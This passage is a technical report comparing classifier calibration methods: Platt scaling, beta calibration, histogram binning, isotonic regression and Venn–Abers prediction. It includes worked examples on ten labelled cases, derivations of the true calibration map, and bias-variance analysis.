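# Platt scaling, isotonic regression and histogram binning compared across score distributions and sample sizes

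## Scores, probabilities and calibration maps

Platt scaling, isotonic regression and histogram binning are three methods for turning the output of a binary classifier into a probability. A binary classifier is a program that sorts cases into two kinds, such as spam and ordinary mail. One kind, usually the one people are looking for, is called "positive" and the other "negative". Most classifiers give each case a numerical score, with higher scores for cases more likely to be positive, and the user picks a threshold above which to act. According to *CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026), John Platt published his method in 1999 for one type of classifier, the support vector machine. Bianca Zadrozny and Charles Elkan applied histogram binning and isotonic regression to the same task in 2001 and 2002.

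OpenAI's moderation service for software developers returns a number between 0 and 1 for each category of harm. In its guide, OpenAI describes this score as the model's confidence that the content belongs in the category. One example in the guide is a frame from a war film with a violence score above 0.8. OpenAI does not say in the guide that this means an 80% chance that the picture is violent. It also warns developers that policies built on the scores may need recalibration as it upgrades the model.

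### Why 0.8 need not mean 80%

Some scores are not on a probability scale. A support vector machine's score is a signed distance from a boundary, so it can be −3 or 17. Other scores look like probabilities but are distorted by the way the classifier computes them.

A naive Bayes classifier treats each feature of a case as independent evidence. In *Beyond sigmoids*, Kull, Silva Filho and Flach (2017) work out what happens when the features are copies of one another. If one feature correctly implies a 2/3 probability that a case is positive, the odds are 2 to 1. When the same feature is entered twice, naive Bayes multiplies the odds to get 4 to 1 and outputs 0.8, although the true probability is still 2/3.

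Random forests tend to give probabilities that are too far from 0 and 1. A forest averages the outputs of many decision trees, so it can output 0 only if every tree does, and noise in a few trees is enough to pull the average away from the end of the scale. In the demonstration in *Probability calibration*, a chapter of the user guide to the Python machine-learning library scikit-learn, the forest's outputs peak near 0.2 and 0.9 and are rarely close to 0 or 1.

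Language models can be miscalibrated too. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) compared six general-purpose models' confidence in their verdicts with how often they were right, using the same items from seven safety benchmarks, about 200 from each. All six were overconfident, with an average gap of about 13 percentage points for the best and 37 for the worst. Fitting a single correction number per model cut the gap by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0 without changing any verdict. Much of the error was therefore systematic, and a simple function of the score could remove it.

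### What calibration means

A classifier is calibrated if, among all the cases that receive score s, a fraction s are positive. Write S for the score and Y for the label, with Y = 1 for a positive. The condition is then

P(Y = 1 | S = s) = s, for every score s the classifier produces.

The calibration condition concerns groups of cases, so a single case, such as a dry day after an 80% forecast of rain, cannot confirm or refute it. *Classifier Calibration* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) reproduces a table from 1920 that groups 123 rain forecasts by stated probability. Rain followed 8 of the 15 (53%) forecasts between 40% and 49%, so those forecasts were a little low.

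Calibration is also a weaker condition than it may sound. Suppose two equally large groups of patients all score 0.3, and the real risk is 10% in one group and 50% in the other. The score is calibrated because 30% of these patients are positive, but no patient's real risk is 30%. Ferrer and Ramos (2024) stress in *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities* that calibration concerns the class given the system's output, while a user would like to know the class given the input.

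Calibrated scores are still useful because they let a user compute a decision threshold from the costs of errors. If a false alarm costs four times as much as a miss, the best rule is to act only when the probability of a positive exceeds 4/(4+1) = 0.8. With uncalibrated scores, the user has to find the threshold by trial and repeat the search whenever the costs change.

A calibrator converts a classifier's scores into probabilities. The user first runs the trained classifier, unchanged, on a set of labelled cases (the calibration set) and records each case's score and label. The calibrator then fits a function from score to probability on these pairs and applies it to every new score. The calibration set must not include cases the classifier was trained on. A classifier separates those cases better than new ones, so a calibrator fitted on the training cases would learn probabilities too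 close to 0 and 1, according to the scikit-learn documentation.

### The true calibration map

The function a calibrator tries to learn exists whether or not anyone can see it. Kängsepp, Valk and Kull (2022), in *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View*, call it the true calibration map, and every classifier has one:

c*(s) = P(Y = 1 | S = s).

On a graph of probability against score, a calibrated classifier has the diagonal as its map, c*(s) = s. For any other classifier the map is some other curve, and Bayes' rule gives it from three ingredients. Let π be the base rate, the share of positives among all cases. Let f₁(s) be the density of scores among positives and f₀(s) the density among negatives; these are the two class score distributions. Positives with a score near s then make up a share of all cases proportional to π·f₁(s), and negatives with such a score a share proportional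 to (1−π)·f₀(s). The fraction of positives at s is therefore

c*(s) = π·f₁(s) / [π·f₁(s) + (1−π)·f₀(s)].

Dividing top and bottom by π·f₁(s) gives the form that Yousef, Traoré and Briguglio (2021), in *Classifier Calibration*, use:

c*(s) = 1 / [1 + (1−π)/(π·L(s))], where L(s) = f₁(s)/f₀(s).

L(s) is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common score s is among positives than among negatives. The odds of a positive at score s equal the base-rate odds, π/(1−π), multiplied by L(s).

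In this example, a classifier's scores run from 0 to 1, with density 2s among positives and 2(1−s) among negatives. The likelihood ratio at score s is therefore s/(1−s). If half of all cases are positive, the base-rate odds are 1, so the odds at score s are also s/(1−s) and the probability of a positive is s. This means the classifier is perfectly calibrated. At a score of 0.8, for example, the odds are 4 to 1 and the probability is 80%.

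If the same classifier is used where only 10% of cases are positive, the base-rate odds are 1/9 and the odds at a score of 0.8 are 4/9. The probability falls to 31% solely because the mix of cases has changed. Counting gives the same answer. Of 10,000 cases, 1,000 are positive, and 32 of those score between 0.79 and 0.81. Of the 9,000 negatives, 72 score in that range, so 32 of the 104 cases there are positive.

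### How the score distributions fix the shape

The base rate multiplies the odds by the same constant at every score, so changing it shifts the whole map up or down on the log-odds scale, ln(p/(1−p)). Everything else about the map depends on L(s), and so on the score distributions of the two classes.

Kull and colleagues derive the map for two standard pairs of distributions. In the first pair, the scores in each class follow a normal distribution, with different means and the same variance. The squared terms in the two densities cancel, which leaves L(s) = exp[γ(s−m)], where m is the midpoint between the means and γ is the distance between them divided by the variance. The log-odds are therefore linear in s, and the map is an S-shaped logistic curve, the form that Platt scaling fits. With means of 0 and 2, a variance of 1 and balanced classes, a score of 2 maps to a probability of 88%. With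 a variance of 4, the same score maps to 62%.

If the scores in each class are normally distributed but the variances differ, the squared terms in the log density ratio no longer cancel. For example, suppose the negatives have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the positives have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2. A score of 0 is then about 0.3 times as common among positives as among negatives, but a score of −3 is about twice as common, because the wider distribution has the higher density far out in both tails. The true calibration map therefore falls and then rises, and a calibrator restricted to non-decreasing functions cannot reproduce it, however many labels it has.

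The second pair suits scores confined between 0 and 1. If the scores in each class follow a beta distribution, a flexible family on that interval, the log-odds take the form a·ln(s) − b·ln(1−s) + c. Depending on a, b and c, the map can be an S, an inverse S that is steep at the ends and flat in the middle, or the diagonal, which leaves scores unchanged. The duplicated naive Bayes feature gives a = b = 1/2, an inverse S that pulls extreme scores back towards the centre. A logistic curve fitted directly to such scores cannot take the inverse-S shape or the diagonal, so it can make an already calibrated classifier worse.

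Infinitely many pairs of score distributions have the same likelihood ratio and therefore, at a given base rate, the same calibration map, so a calibrator does not have to recover the distributions. Kull and colleagues point out that a logistic fit is correct whenever the ratio has the form it would have for two normal distributions of equal variance, even if the scores are not normal.

### Where the scores are dense

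In this literature, "score distribution" can also mean the distribution of all the scores together, with the classes mixed. Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, treat this distribution and the true calibration curve as two independent features of a model that together determine its calibration error. Two classifiers can have the same calibration map but quite different score distributions. A calibrator has to learn the map, and the score distribution determines how many labels are available to estimate each part of it.

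In the example above with balanced classes, the scores happen to spread evenly, so about 100 of 1,000 labels fall in each tenth of the scale. At a base rate of 10%, about 172 fall in the lowest tenth and 28 in the highest. In the highest tenth, 68% of cases are truly positive, but an estimate of that share from 28 labels has a standard error of about 9 percentage points, compared with about half a point in the lowest tenth.

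Real scores can be far more lopsided. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) studies a guard, a model that screens other models' inputs and outputs for harmful content. The version that reasons before its verdict puts 99.8% of its scores at 0 or 1. About two of every 1,000 labelled cases would land in between, so no calibrator could learn much about the middle of the map. This would matter little on average, since hardly any new cases would land there either. A claim that a calibrator copes well with "skewed scores" may therefore mean that it can fit an awkwardly shaped map or that it can work with few labels on part of the map, and these problems have different remedies.

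### Measuring the result

Two common error measures, the Brier score and log loss, are proper scores, which are average penalties that are lowest when the predictions equal the true probabilities. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the label (1 or 0). Brier's original version sums over both classes and is twice as large. Log loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the predicted probability of the actual label. It is infinite if any positive example has a predicted probability of exactly 0.

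A proper score splits into calibration loss and refinement loss. Calibration loss is the penalty for stating the wrong probabilities. Refinement loss is what would remain if every prediction equalled the true share of positives among the cases that received it, so it measures how poorly the predictions separate the classes. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures only miscalibration. It groups the predictions into bins and averages the gap between each bin's mean prediction and its observed share of positives, weighted by the number of cases in the bin. Its value depends on the choice of bins.

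Suppose a classifier scores 100 cases. Fifty get 0.8, of which 30 are positive, and fifty get 0.2, of which 10 are positive. The score of 0.2 matches the fraction of positives in its group, but the score of 0.8 should be 0.6. The table compares these scores with a corrected version and with a predictor that assigns every case the base rate, 0.4.

| | Original scores (0.8 and 0.2) | Corrected (0.6 and 0.2) | Always 0.4 |
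|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| – calibration loss | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |
| – refinement loss | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| Log loss | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| ECE | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |

The constant predictor is perfectly calibrated, since 40% of the cases to which it assigns 0.4 are positive. But it is useless because it cannot rank any case above another, and it does worse than the miscalibrated original on both proper scores. Ferrer and Ramos conclude that calibration measures should not be used to judge how good a system's probabilities are, and that their proper use is diagnosis during development.

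A model can also rank cases well and be poorly calibrated. Squaring every score between 0 and 1, for example, keeps the cases in the same order but turns 0.8 into 0.64. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), a comparison of guard models, Qwen3Guard and WildGuard are among the strongest at telling safe from unsafe content, but their confidence is less reliable than that of the paper's own LLaDA-Guard.

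A calibrator changes only the probabilities and cannot add information that the score lacks. Berta and colleagues point out that no function of the scores can reduce refinement loss. A one-to-one function leaves it unchanged, and one that merges different scores into a single value can raise it. A calibrator that lowers the Brier score must therefore have reduced calibration loss by more than any increase in refinement loss.

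### The question

Yousef and colleagues treat the classifier as a black box. The calibrator is given only n pairs of score and label, and must produce an estimate ĉ(s) as close as possible to c*(s). In a simulation, the researcher chooses the class score distributions and can therefore measure the distance between the two curves directly. On real data c* is unknown, so the estimate has to be judged against the labels.

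Kängsepp and colleagues prove that this substitution is sound on average. When one calibrator has a lower expected proper loss than another, it is closer to the true map by the same amount, with closeness measured in the way that matches the loss. For the Brier score the reason is a short identity. At a given score the expected penalty is

(ĉ − c*)² + c*(1 − c*).

The second term is the same for every calibrator, so it cancels out of any comparison, but it can still obscure the first in a small test set. For the cases scored 0.8 in the table, miscalibration contributes 0.04 and the unavoidable part 0.24, and two competent calibrators will usually differ by much less than 0.04. Comparisons on real data therefore need many test cases, or many datasets, to distinguish between calibrators.

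This report compares Platt scaling, isotonic regression, histogram binning and two related methods. Beta calibration fits the three-parameter curve above, and Venn–Abers prediction builds on isotonic regression. The aim is to find which of the five comes closest to the true map, given one score per case and n labels.

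## How each calibrator turns a score into a probability

Ten labelled cases are enough to work through every calibrator by hand. Suppose a classifier gives them the scores 0.05, 0.15, 0.25 and so on up to 0.95, and the labels, in order, are 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1. Positives become more common as the score rises, but one positive has a low score (0.25) and one negative has a high score (0.75). Ten cases are too few to calibrate a real classifier, but a set this small exaggerates the differences between the methods, which makes them easy to see.

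### Platt scaling

Platt scaling gives a score s the probability

p(s) = 1 / [1 + exp(−(αs + β))].

Platt scaling makes the log-odds of the output probability a linear function of the score s, αs + β. The slope α sets how steeply the probability rises, and the probability is 1/2 at s = −β/α.

Platt (1999), in *Probabilistic Outputs for Support Vector Machines and Comparisons to Regularized Likelihood Methods*, trained a support vector machine as usual and then fitted a logistic curve to its scores to turn them into probabilities. A trained support vector machine depends on only some of its training cases, and a similar model trained to output probabilities directly loses this sparsity. Platt chose the logistic curve because the scores in each class seemed to fall off exponentially, and Bayes' rule applied to two exponentials gives a logistic curve. To get scores for cases the machine had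 not trained on, Platt suggested either holding out 30% of the data or splitting the data into three parts and scoring each part with a machine trained on the other two.

Fitting means choosing α and β to minimise the log loss on the calibration set:

−Σ [yᵢ ln pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) ln(1 − pᵢ)].

This is ordinary logistic regression with the score as the only feature. At the minimum, two equations hold:

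Σ pᵢ = Σ yᵢ and Σ sᵢpᵢ = Σ sᵢyᵢ.

Platt scaling fits a sigmoid by solving two equations. The first makes the average output equal the share of positives in the calibration set, and the second sets the steepness, α. In the ten-case example, the outputs must add up to 5, and the outputs multiplied by their scores must add up to 3.25. Reversing the order of the labels and swapping 0 with 1 leaves them unchanged, so the curve's midpoint must be at a score of 0.5. The second equation then gives α ≈ 4.4. The curve gives the lowest score a probability of 0.12 and the highest 0.88.

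Platt added a refinement that many descriptions leave out. Before fitting, it replaces the labels 1 and 0 with the targets

t₊ = (N₊ + 1)/(N₊ + 2) and t₋ = 1/(N₋ + 2),

where N₊ and N₋ are the numbers of positives and negatives in the calibration set. With five of each, the targets are 6/7 and 1/7. The steepness drops from 4.4 to 2.8, and the top score gets 0.78 instead of 0.88. With 1,000 positives the upper target is 0.999 and the change hardly matters.

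If every positive in the calibration set outscores every negative, no curve fits the unsmoothed labels best, because a steeper one always has a lower loss. Smoothed targets lie strictly between 0 and 1, which makes the best α finite. According to EPFL's online encyclopaedia, the smoothing formula follows from Bayes' rule with a uniform prior over the labels. It has the same form as the Laplace correction, which replaces a proportion k/n with (k+1)/(n+2).

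Platt also published pseudo-code for the fit, but it had faults. In *A Note on Platt's Probabilistic Outputs for Support Vector Machines*, Lin, Lin and Weng found that one loop used the wrong target value, that the procedure could fail to converge, and that subtracting a probability close to 1 from 1 lost most of the significant digits. They proved that the fitting problem is convex, so every local minimum is a global one, and replaced the procedure with Newton's method plus a check that each step lowers the loss. They then compared their code with the old code, with its loop corrected, on 110 fitting problems from each of two data sets. Both reached the same answer on one data set, but on the other the old code averaged 589 overflow errors per problem and ended at a slightly worse fit. The support vector library LIBSVM has used the new version since release 2.6.

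When a classifier's scores are already probabilities, there is a choice of input. Berta and colleagues test both options. One puts the probability itself into the formula, as scikit-learn does. The other uses the score's log-odds, so that

ln[p/(1−p)] = α·ln[s/(1−s)] + β.

With α = 1 and β = 0, the log-odds version returns the score unchanged. Fixing β at 0 and fitting only α gives temperature scaling, a common method for neural networks. On the ten cases, the log-odds version gives α ≈ 0.91 and assigns the top score a probability of 0.94, compared with 0.88 for the first version. Published results for "Platt scaling" are therefore comparable only if they use the same input.

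### Beta calibration

Beta calibration fits the three-parameter curve from the previous section, which treats the two ends of the scale separately:

ln[p/(1−p)] = a·ln(s) − b·ln(1−s) + c.

When s is close to 0, ln(1−s) is almost 0, so a controls how quickly the output approaches 0. Similarly, b controls how quickly the output approaches 1 when s is close to 1. With a = 1, b = 1/2 and c = 0, for example, a score of 0.01 stays at about 0.01, while a score of 0.99 falls to 0.91. These values would suit a classifier that is reliable when it is confident of a negative but overconfident about positives.

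Kull and colleagues first published the method in April 2017 in a shorter paper, *Beta calibration*, and extended it later that year. They show that standard logistic regression software can fit it, using ln(s) and −ln(1−s) as the two features for each calibration case. The two coefficients are a and b, and the intercept is c. If a and b are constrained to be equal, the formula becomes Platt scaling on log-odds. The fit to the ten example cases gives a = b ≈ 0.91 and c = 0 even without that constraint, because their labels are symmetric. The two methods would give different results if the labels had more errors at one end of the score range than at the other.

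A negative a or b would make the curve fall somewhere. Kull and colleagues never saw this in their experiments, but their remedy is to set the negative coefficient to zero and refit the rest. Scores outside the interval from 0 to 1, such as those of a support vector machine, first have to be mapped into it by a fixed increasing function. Scores of exactly 0 or 1 make one of the logarithms infinite, so the user has to move them slightly inwards before fitting.

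### Histogram binning

Histogram binning divides the scores into intervals, called bins. Every new case gets the share of positives among the calibration cases in its bin:

p(s) = (positives in the bin) / (all cases in the bin).

In *Obtaining calibrated probability estimates from decision trees and naive Bayesian classifiers* (2001), Zadrozny and Elkan applied histogram binning to a charity's mailing list. Each letter cost $0.68, so writing to a past donor was worthwhile only if the probability of a gift times its expected size exceeded that amount. The probability threshold therefore differed from person to person, and the naive Bayes probabilities were too extreme to compare with it. Zadrozny and Elkan sorted the 95,412 training cases by score, divided them into ten bins of equal size and used the share of donors in each bin as the probability for scores in that bin. They reused the classifier's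 training cases for this step, which they thought was safe for naive Bayes, but they advised using separate cases for most other classifiers.

Equal-mass bins, also called quantile bins, each hold the same number of cases. Equal-width bins each cover the same range of scores, such as 0 to 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.2. Equal-width bins are simpler, but some can be nearly empty. With the guard model from the previous section, almost all cases would fall in the two outermost bins.

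An empty bin has no cases from which to calculate a share of positives, so the software has to supply a value. Berta and colleagues use the share of positives in the whole calibration set. If 5% of all cases are positive, an empty bin between 0.8 and 0.9 would output 0.05, even if the bins on either side output 0.7 and 0.95. Equal-mass bins avoid this, but when many cases have the same score, several bin boundaries fall on the same value, and merging them leaves fewer bins than the user requested.

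Two equal-mass bins split the ten cases into the lower five, with one positive, and the upper five, with four, so the outputs are 0.2 and 0.8. If the boundary is at 0.5, a score of 0.49 gets 0.2 and a score of 0.51 gets 0.8. *Better Classifier Calibration for Small Data Sets* (Alasalmi, Suutala and colleagues, 2020) lists such jumps among the drawbacks of binning, along with the need to choose the number of bins, which the next section covers.

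Ten equal-width bins would hold one case each, so histogram binning would return each case's label as its probability. A score of 0.25 would get a probability of 1 and a score of 0.35 a probability of 0, because the method allows a higher bin to have a lower output than the bin below it.

The Laplace correction pulls every estimate towards 1/2, so it would change 1/5 and 4/5 in the two-bin example to 2/7 and 5/7. Zadrozny and Elkan discuss it for the leaves of decision trees, which can also contain few cases, and the same arithmetic applies to bins. They point out that pulling estimates towards 1/2 makes little sense when only 5% of cases are positive. For their trees they pulled the estimates towards the overall share of positives instead, replacing k/n with (k + bm)/(n + m), where b is that share and a larger m gives a stronger pull. They suggested choosing m so that bm is about 10.

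### Isotonic regression

Isotonic regression finds the non-decreasing function that fits the calibration labels best. Zadrozny and Elkan (2002), in *Transforming classifier scores into accurate multiclass probability estimates*, brought it to calibration as one step in a method for problems with more than two classes. The standard way of computing it, the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm, is older. It runs as follows:

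1. Sort the calibration cases by score and make each distinct score a block. The value of a block is the share of positives in it.
2. Look for two neighbouring blocks where the left one has a higher value than the right one. These are the "violators".
3. Merge them into one block, whose value is the share of positives among all its cases.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no violators remain.

Each merge removes one block, so the process must end. On the ten cases it takes four merges:

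| Score | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Merge 0.25 and 0.35 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Add 0.45 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Merge 0.65 and 0.75 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| Add 0.55 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1 | 1 |

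The result is a staircase with four steps. The height of each step is the share of positives among its cases, so isotonic regression amounts to histogram binning in which the labels determine the bin edges. Of all non-decreasing functions, this staircase has both the lowest Brier score and the lowest log loss on the calibration set, so the user does not have to choose which one to minimize. With a logistic curve, the two measures lead to different parameters.

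The same probabilities can be read from a graph of the running total of positives against the running number of cases, starting at (0, 0). After five cases, for example, there is one positive, which gives the point (5, 1). For the ten cases, a string pulled tight beneath the points from first to last bends at (2, 0), (5, 1) and (8, 3). The slopes of its four pieces are the fitted probabilities, 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Statisticians call the string's shape the greatest convex minorant, and fast implementations use it.

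Isotonic regression determines a unique value at each score in the calibration set, but it does not determine the function between those scores (*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, 2024). A new case with a score of 0.50 lies halfway between two calibration scores whose fitted values are 1/3 and 2/3. The scikit-learn implementation interpolates linearly and gives 1/2. Another convention uses the value at the nearest calibration score, which gives 1/3 or 2/3 depending on how ties are broken. The choice matters less as the calibration set grows, because the gaps between scores shrink.

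### Venn–Abers prediction

In the example, isotonic regression assigns a probability of 1 to any score above 0.85, based on two cases. *Venn-Abers Predictors* (Vovk and Petej, 2012) introduces a modification of isotonic regression that shows how fragile such an estimate is.

For each new case, the method adds the case to the calibration set twice, first with the label 0 and then with the label 1, and runs isotonic regression each time. The fitted value at the new case's score is p₀ in the first run and p₁ in the second. A new case with a score of 0.97 merges with the two positives below it when labelled 0, so p₀ = 2/3, and joins the top step when labelled 1, so p₁ = 1. For a new case at 0.50, the two runs give 1/4 and 3/4, so with only ten labels the estimates in the middle of the scale are very uncertain.

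If the calibration cases and the new case are independent draws from the same population, one of the two probabilities is guaranteed to be perfectly calibrated, namely p₁ if the new case is positive and p₀ if it is negative. This holds because, once the new case has its true label, nothing distinguishes it from the other cases in the enlarged set, so it is equally likely to be any of the cases in its block. The correct probability is therefore the share of positives in the block, which is the block's value.

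No one knows at prediction time which of the two probabilities is calibrated, so the guarantee is useful in practice only when they are close. The guarantee also doesn't ensure that the predictions separate the classes. Vovk and Petej give the example of a predictor that ignores the scores. On a set with 5 positives among 10 cases, it would output 5/11 and 6/11 for every new case, and the same guarantee would hold.

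Many uses need a single number. Vovk and Petej obtain one by limiting the worst regret. If the true label is 1, predicting p instead of p₁ costs an extra ln(p₁/p) in log loss. If it is 0, predicting p instead of p₀ costs an extra ln[(1−p₀)/(1−p)]. Setting the two equal gives

p = p₁ / (1 − p₀ + p₁).

The new case at 0.97 therefore gets 1/(1/3 + 1) = 0.75. The same reasoning with the Brier score gives p₁ + p₀²/2 − p₁²/2, or 0.72. Vovk and Petej merged the pairs only to compare their method with others. They advise users to keep both numbers because the gap between them measures uncertainty. The gap shrinks with more data. *Generalized Venn and Venn-Abers Calibration with Applications in Conformal Prediction* (2025) attributes this to the stability of isotonic regression, in which one added case changes a large fit only slightly.

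A merged output can never be exactly 0 or 1. Vovk, Petej and Fedorova (2015) show in *Large-scale probabilistic prediction with and without validity guarantees* that the log-loss version always lies between 1/(N₋ + 2) and (N₊ + 1)/(N₊ + 2), which are Platt's two smoothed targets. Platt scaling can go outside this range, although they state that it does not. A rising logistic curve keeps approaching 1, so a new score far above the others can receive a probability higher than the upper target.

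The 2012 version was slow because it retrained the classifier twice for every new case. Vovk and Petej also tried a simplified version that trains the classifier only once, but it loses the guarantee because the classifier was trained on the calibration cases. The 2015 paper restores the guarantee by fitting the calibrator on held-out cases, as the other methods do. It also computes p₀ and p₁ in advance for every possible position of a new score, so each prediction needs only a quick search of a sorted list.

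### Three hybrids

Scaling-binning, which Berta and colleagues credit to Kumar and colleagues, fits Platt scaling first and then puts its outputs into bins. In the original method, each bin returns the average of the Platt outputs in it. If each bin returned the share of positive labels instead, Platt scaling would make no difference, because equal-mass bins would contain the same cases with or without it. On the ten cases, two bins would return 0.27 and 0.73 using the Platt averages, compared with 0.2 and 0.8 using the label shares.

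Bayesian binning into quantiles averages the outputs of many equal-mass binnings with different numbers of bins, weighting each binning by its probability given the calibration data. If the only candidates were one bin and two bins, with weights of 1/4 and 3/4, the lowest score in the example would get 1/4 × 0.5 + 3/4 × 0.2 = 0.275.

Centred isotonic regression removes the flat steps of the staircase. It runs the usual algorithm, places each block's value at the average score of its cases, and joins these points with straight lines. The four blocks in the example are centred at 0.10, 0.35, 0.65 and 0.90. The scores 0.25, 0.35 and 0.45, which all got 1/3 before, now get 0.20, 0.33 and 0.44. The function stays flat beyond the outermost centres, so scores of 0.05 and 0.95 still get 0 and 1.

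### The outputs and properties compared

The table gives each method's output at the ten scores. The Platt columns use the score itself as input, and the Venn–Abers column shows the merged probability for a new case with that score.

| Score | Label | Platt, plain labels | Platt, smoothed | Beta | Two equal-mass bins | Isotonic | Venn–Abers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.25 |
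| 0.15 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.29 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| 0.35 | 0 | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| 0.45 | 0 | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| 0.55 | 1 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| 0.65 | 1 | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| 0.85 | 1 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 1 | 0.71 |
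| 0.95 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.94 | 0.80 | 1 | 0.75 |

The methods differ most at the lowest and highest scores. For the top score, their outputs range from 0.75 to 1, although all of them come from the same ten labels. The smoothed Platt curve and Venn–Abers prediction give similar outputs for that score because both allow for the chance that the next case will have the other label.

The next table compares the methods. Ties can raise refinement loss, and outputs of exactly 0 or 1 are a risk mainly under log loss.

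| Method | Fitted quantities | Keeps the order of cases? | Creates ties? | Outputs of exactly 0 or 1? | Work to fit and to apply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling | 2 | Yes, if α is positive | No | No; on log-odds, only for scores of 0 or 1 | A few passes over the data; one formula |
| Beta calibration | 3 | Yes, if a and b are positive | No | Only for scores of 0 or 1 | As for Platt, slightly slower; one formula |
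| Histogram binning | 1 per bin | Not always | Yes, throughout each bin | Yes, if a bin holds only one class | One count, plus a sort for equal-mass bins; find the bin |
| Isotonic regression | 1 per block; the data set the number | Yes, apart from ties | Yes, within each block | Yes, if the lowest case is negative or the highest is positive | One sort and one pass; find the step |
| Venn–Abers prediction | 2 isotonic fits per new score | Yes, apart from ties | Yes | No, once merged | One sort and a few passes; search a sorted list |

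Computing time seldom determines which calibrator to use. Kull and colleagues report that fitting a logistic or beta curve usually takes orders of magnitude less time than training the classifier. Prediction time can matter more when a service handles many cases. Manokhin and Grønhaug (2026), in *Classifier Calibration at Scale*, measured it for 21 classifiers. On average, Venn–Abers prediction raised the processor time needed for predictions by about 140% and Platt scaling raised it by 47%, while beta calibration and isotonic regression left it almost unchanged. Platt's formula is no more complicated than the beta formula, so the 47% increase is probably due to the software, not the method. The percentages are relative to the classifier's own running time, so a calibrator that doubles the prediction time of a very fast classifier may barely increase that of a slow one.

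## What theory predicts about bias, variance and sample size

A calibrator can miss the true calibration map for two reasons. Its formula may be unable to take the map's shape, and the resulting error, the bias, remains however many labels the user collects. The labels are also a chance draw, and another draw would have given another fit. This error, the variance, shrinks as the calibration set grows. If ĉ(s) is the fitted probability at score s, then over many calibration sets of the same size

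average of (ĉ(s) − c*(s))² = bias(s)² + variance(s).

Platt scaling fits only two parameters, so its variance is small, and its bias depends on how well a sigmoid fits the true map from scores to probabilities. Histogram binning can fit almost any curve and isotonic regression almost any rising one, but both have more variance. In simple cases, a short calculation gives the number of labels needed for these flexible methods to have lower error than Platt scaling.

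### Which score distributions suit which formula

The log-odds of the true calibration map equal the log of the likelihood ratio, ln L(s), plus a constant set by the base rate. A formula for the log-odds with a free constant term can therefore represent the true map exactly whenever it can match ln L(s) up to an additive constant.

Platt scaling on the raw score is exact only if ln L(s) is a straight line. Many pairs of distributions besides the equal-variance normals described earlier meet this condition. For any distribution of negatives, ln L(s) is a line with slope α if the positives' density is the negatives' density multiplied by e^(αs) and rescaled to integrate to 1. For example, suppose scores are positive-valued, with density 2e^(−2s) among negatives and e^(−s) among positives. Both distributions are strongly skewed, yet L(s) = e^s/2 and Platt's curve is exact.

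Beta calibration can match the true calibration curve when the ratio of the positive-class to negative-class score densities is proportional to s^a/(1−s)^b, whereas Platt scaling on raw scores requires e^(αs). The standard example for beta calibration is scores that follow a beta distribution in each class. When a = b, the condition is the same as for Platt scaling on log-odds, which holds, for example, when the log-odds are normally distributed in each class with equal variances.

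| Calibrator | Has no bias when |
|---|---|
| Platt scaling on scores | ln L(s) is linear in s |
| Platt scaling on log-odds | ln L(s) is linear in ln[s/(1−s)] |
| Beta calibration | ln L(s) is linear in ln(s) and ln(1−s) together, with a and b not negative |
| Isotonic regression, Venn–Abers prediction | L(s) never decreases (a small bias remains with few labels) |
| Histogram binning | L(s) is constant within each bin; narrow bins come close for any smooth L(s) |

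### Platt scaling on scores that are already calibrated

A good calibrator should leave the scores of an already calibrated classifier unchanged. Platt scaling on probabilities cannot do this, because αs + β would have to equal the log-odds, ln[s/(1−s)], at every s between 0 and 1. The log-odds go to minus infinity at 0 and to infinity at 1, while αs + β stays between β and α + β. Platt scaling on log-odds can do it, with α = 1 and β = 0.

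How much Platt scaling harms calibrated scores depends on where they lie. Suppose they spread evenly between 0 and 1. With unlimited labels, Platt's two fitting equations require an average output of 1/2 and an average of score times output of 1/3, which gives α ≈ 5.2 and β ≈ −2.6. The fitted curve turns 0.7 into 0.74, 0.9 into 0.89 and 1 into 0.93. Low scores shift symmetrically. The root-mean-square error is about 0.031, and extra labels do not reduce it. In one of Kull and colleagues' examples with real scores, naive Bayes was already well calibrated, and logistic calibration worsened both its log loss and its Brier score.

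### When the true probability rises again at low scores

Isotonic regression cannot follow the falling and rising map that normal scores with unequal variances produce. For such scores, Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration*, derive log-odds of the form as² + bs + c. With means m₊ and m₋ and standard deviations σ₊ and σ₋ for positives and negatives,

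a = 1/(2σ₋²) − 1/(2σ₊²) and b = m₊/σ₊² − m₋/σ₋².

The constant c collects the remaining terms, including the base rate.

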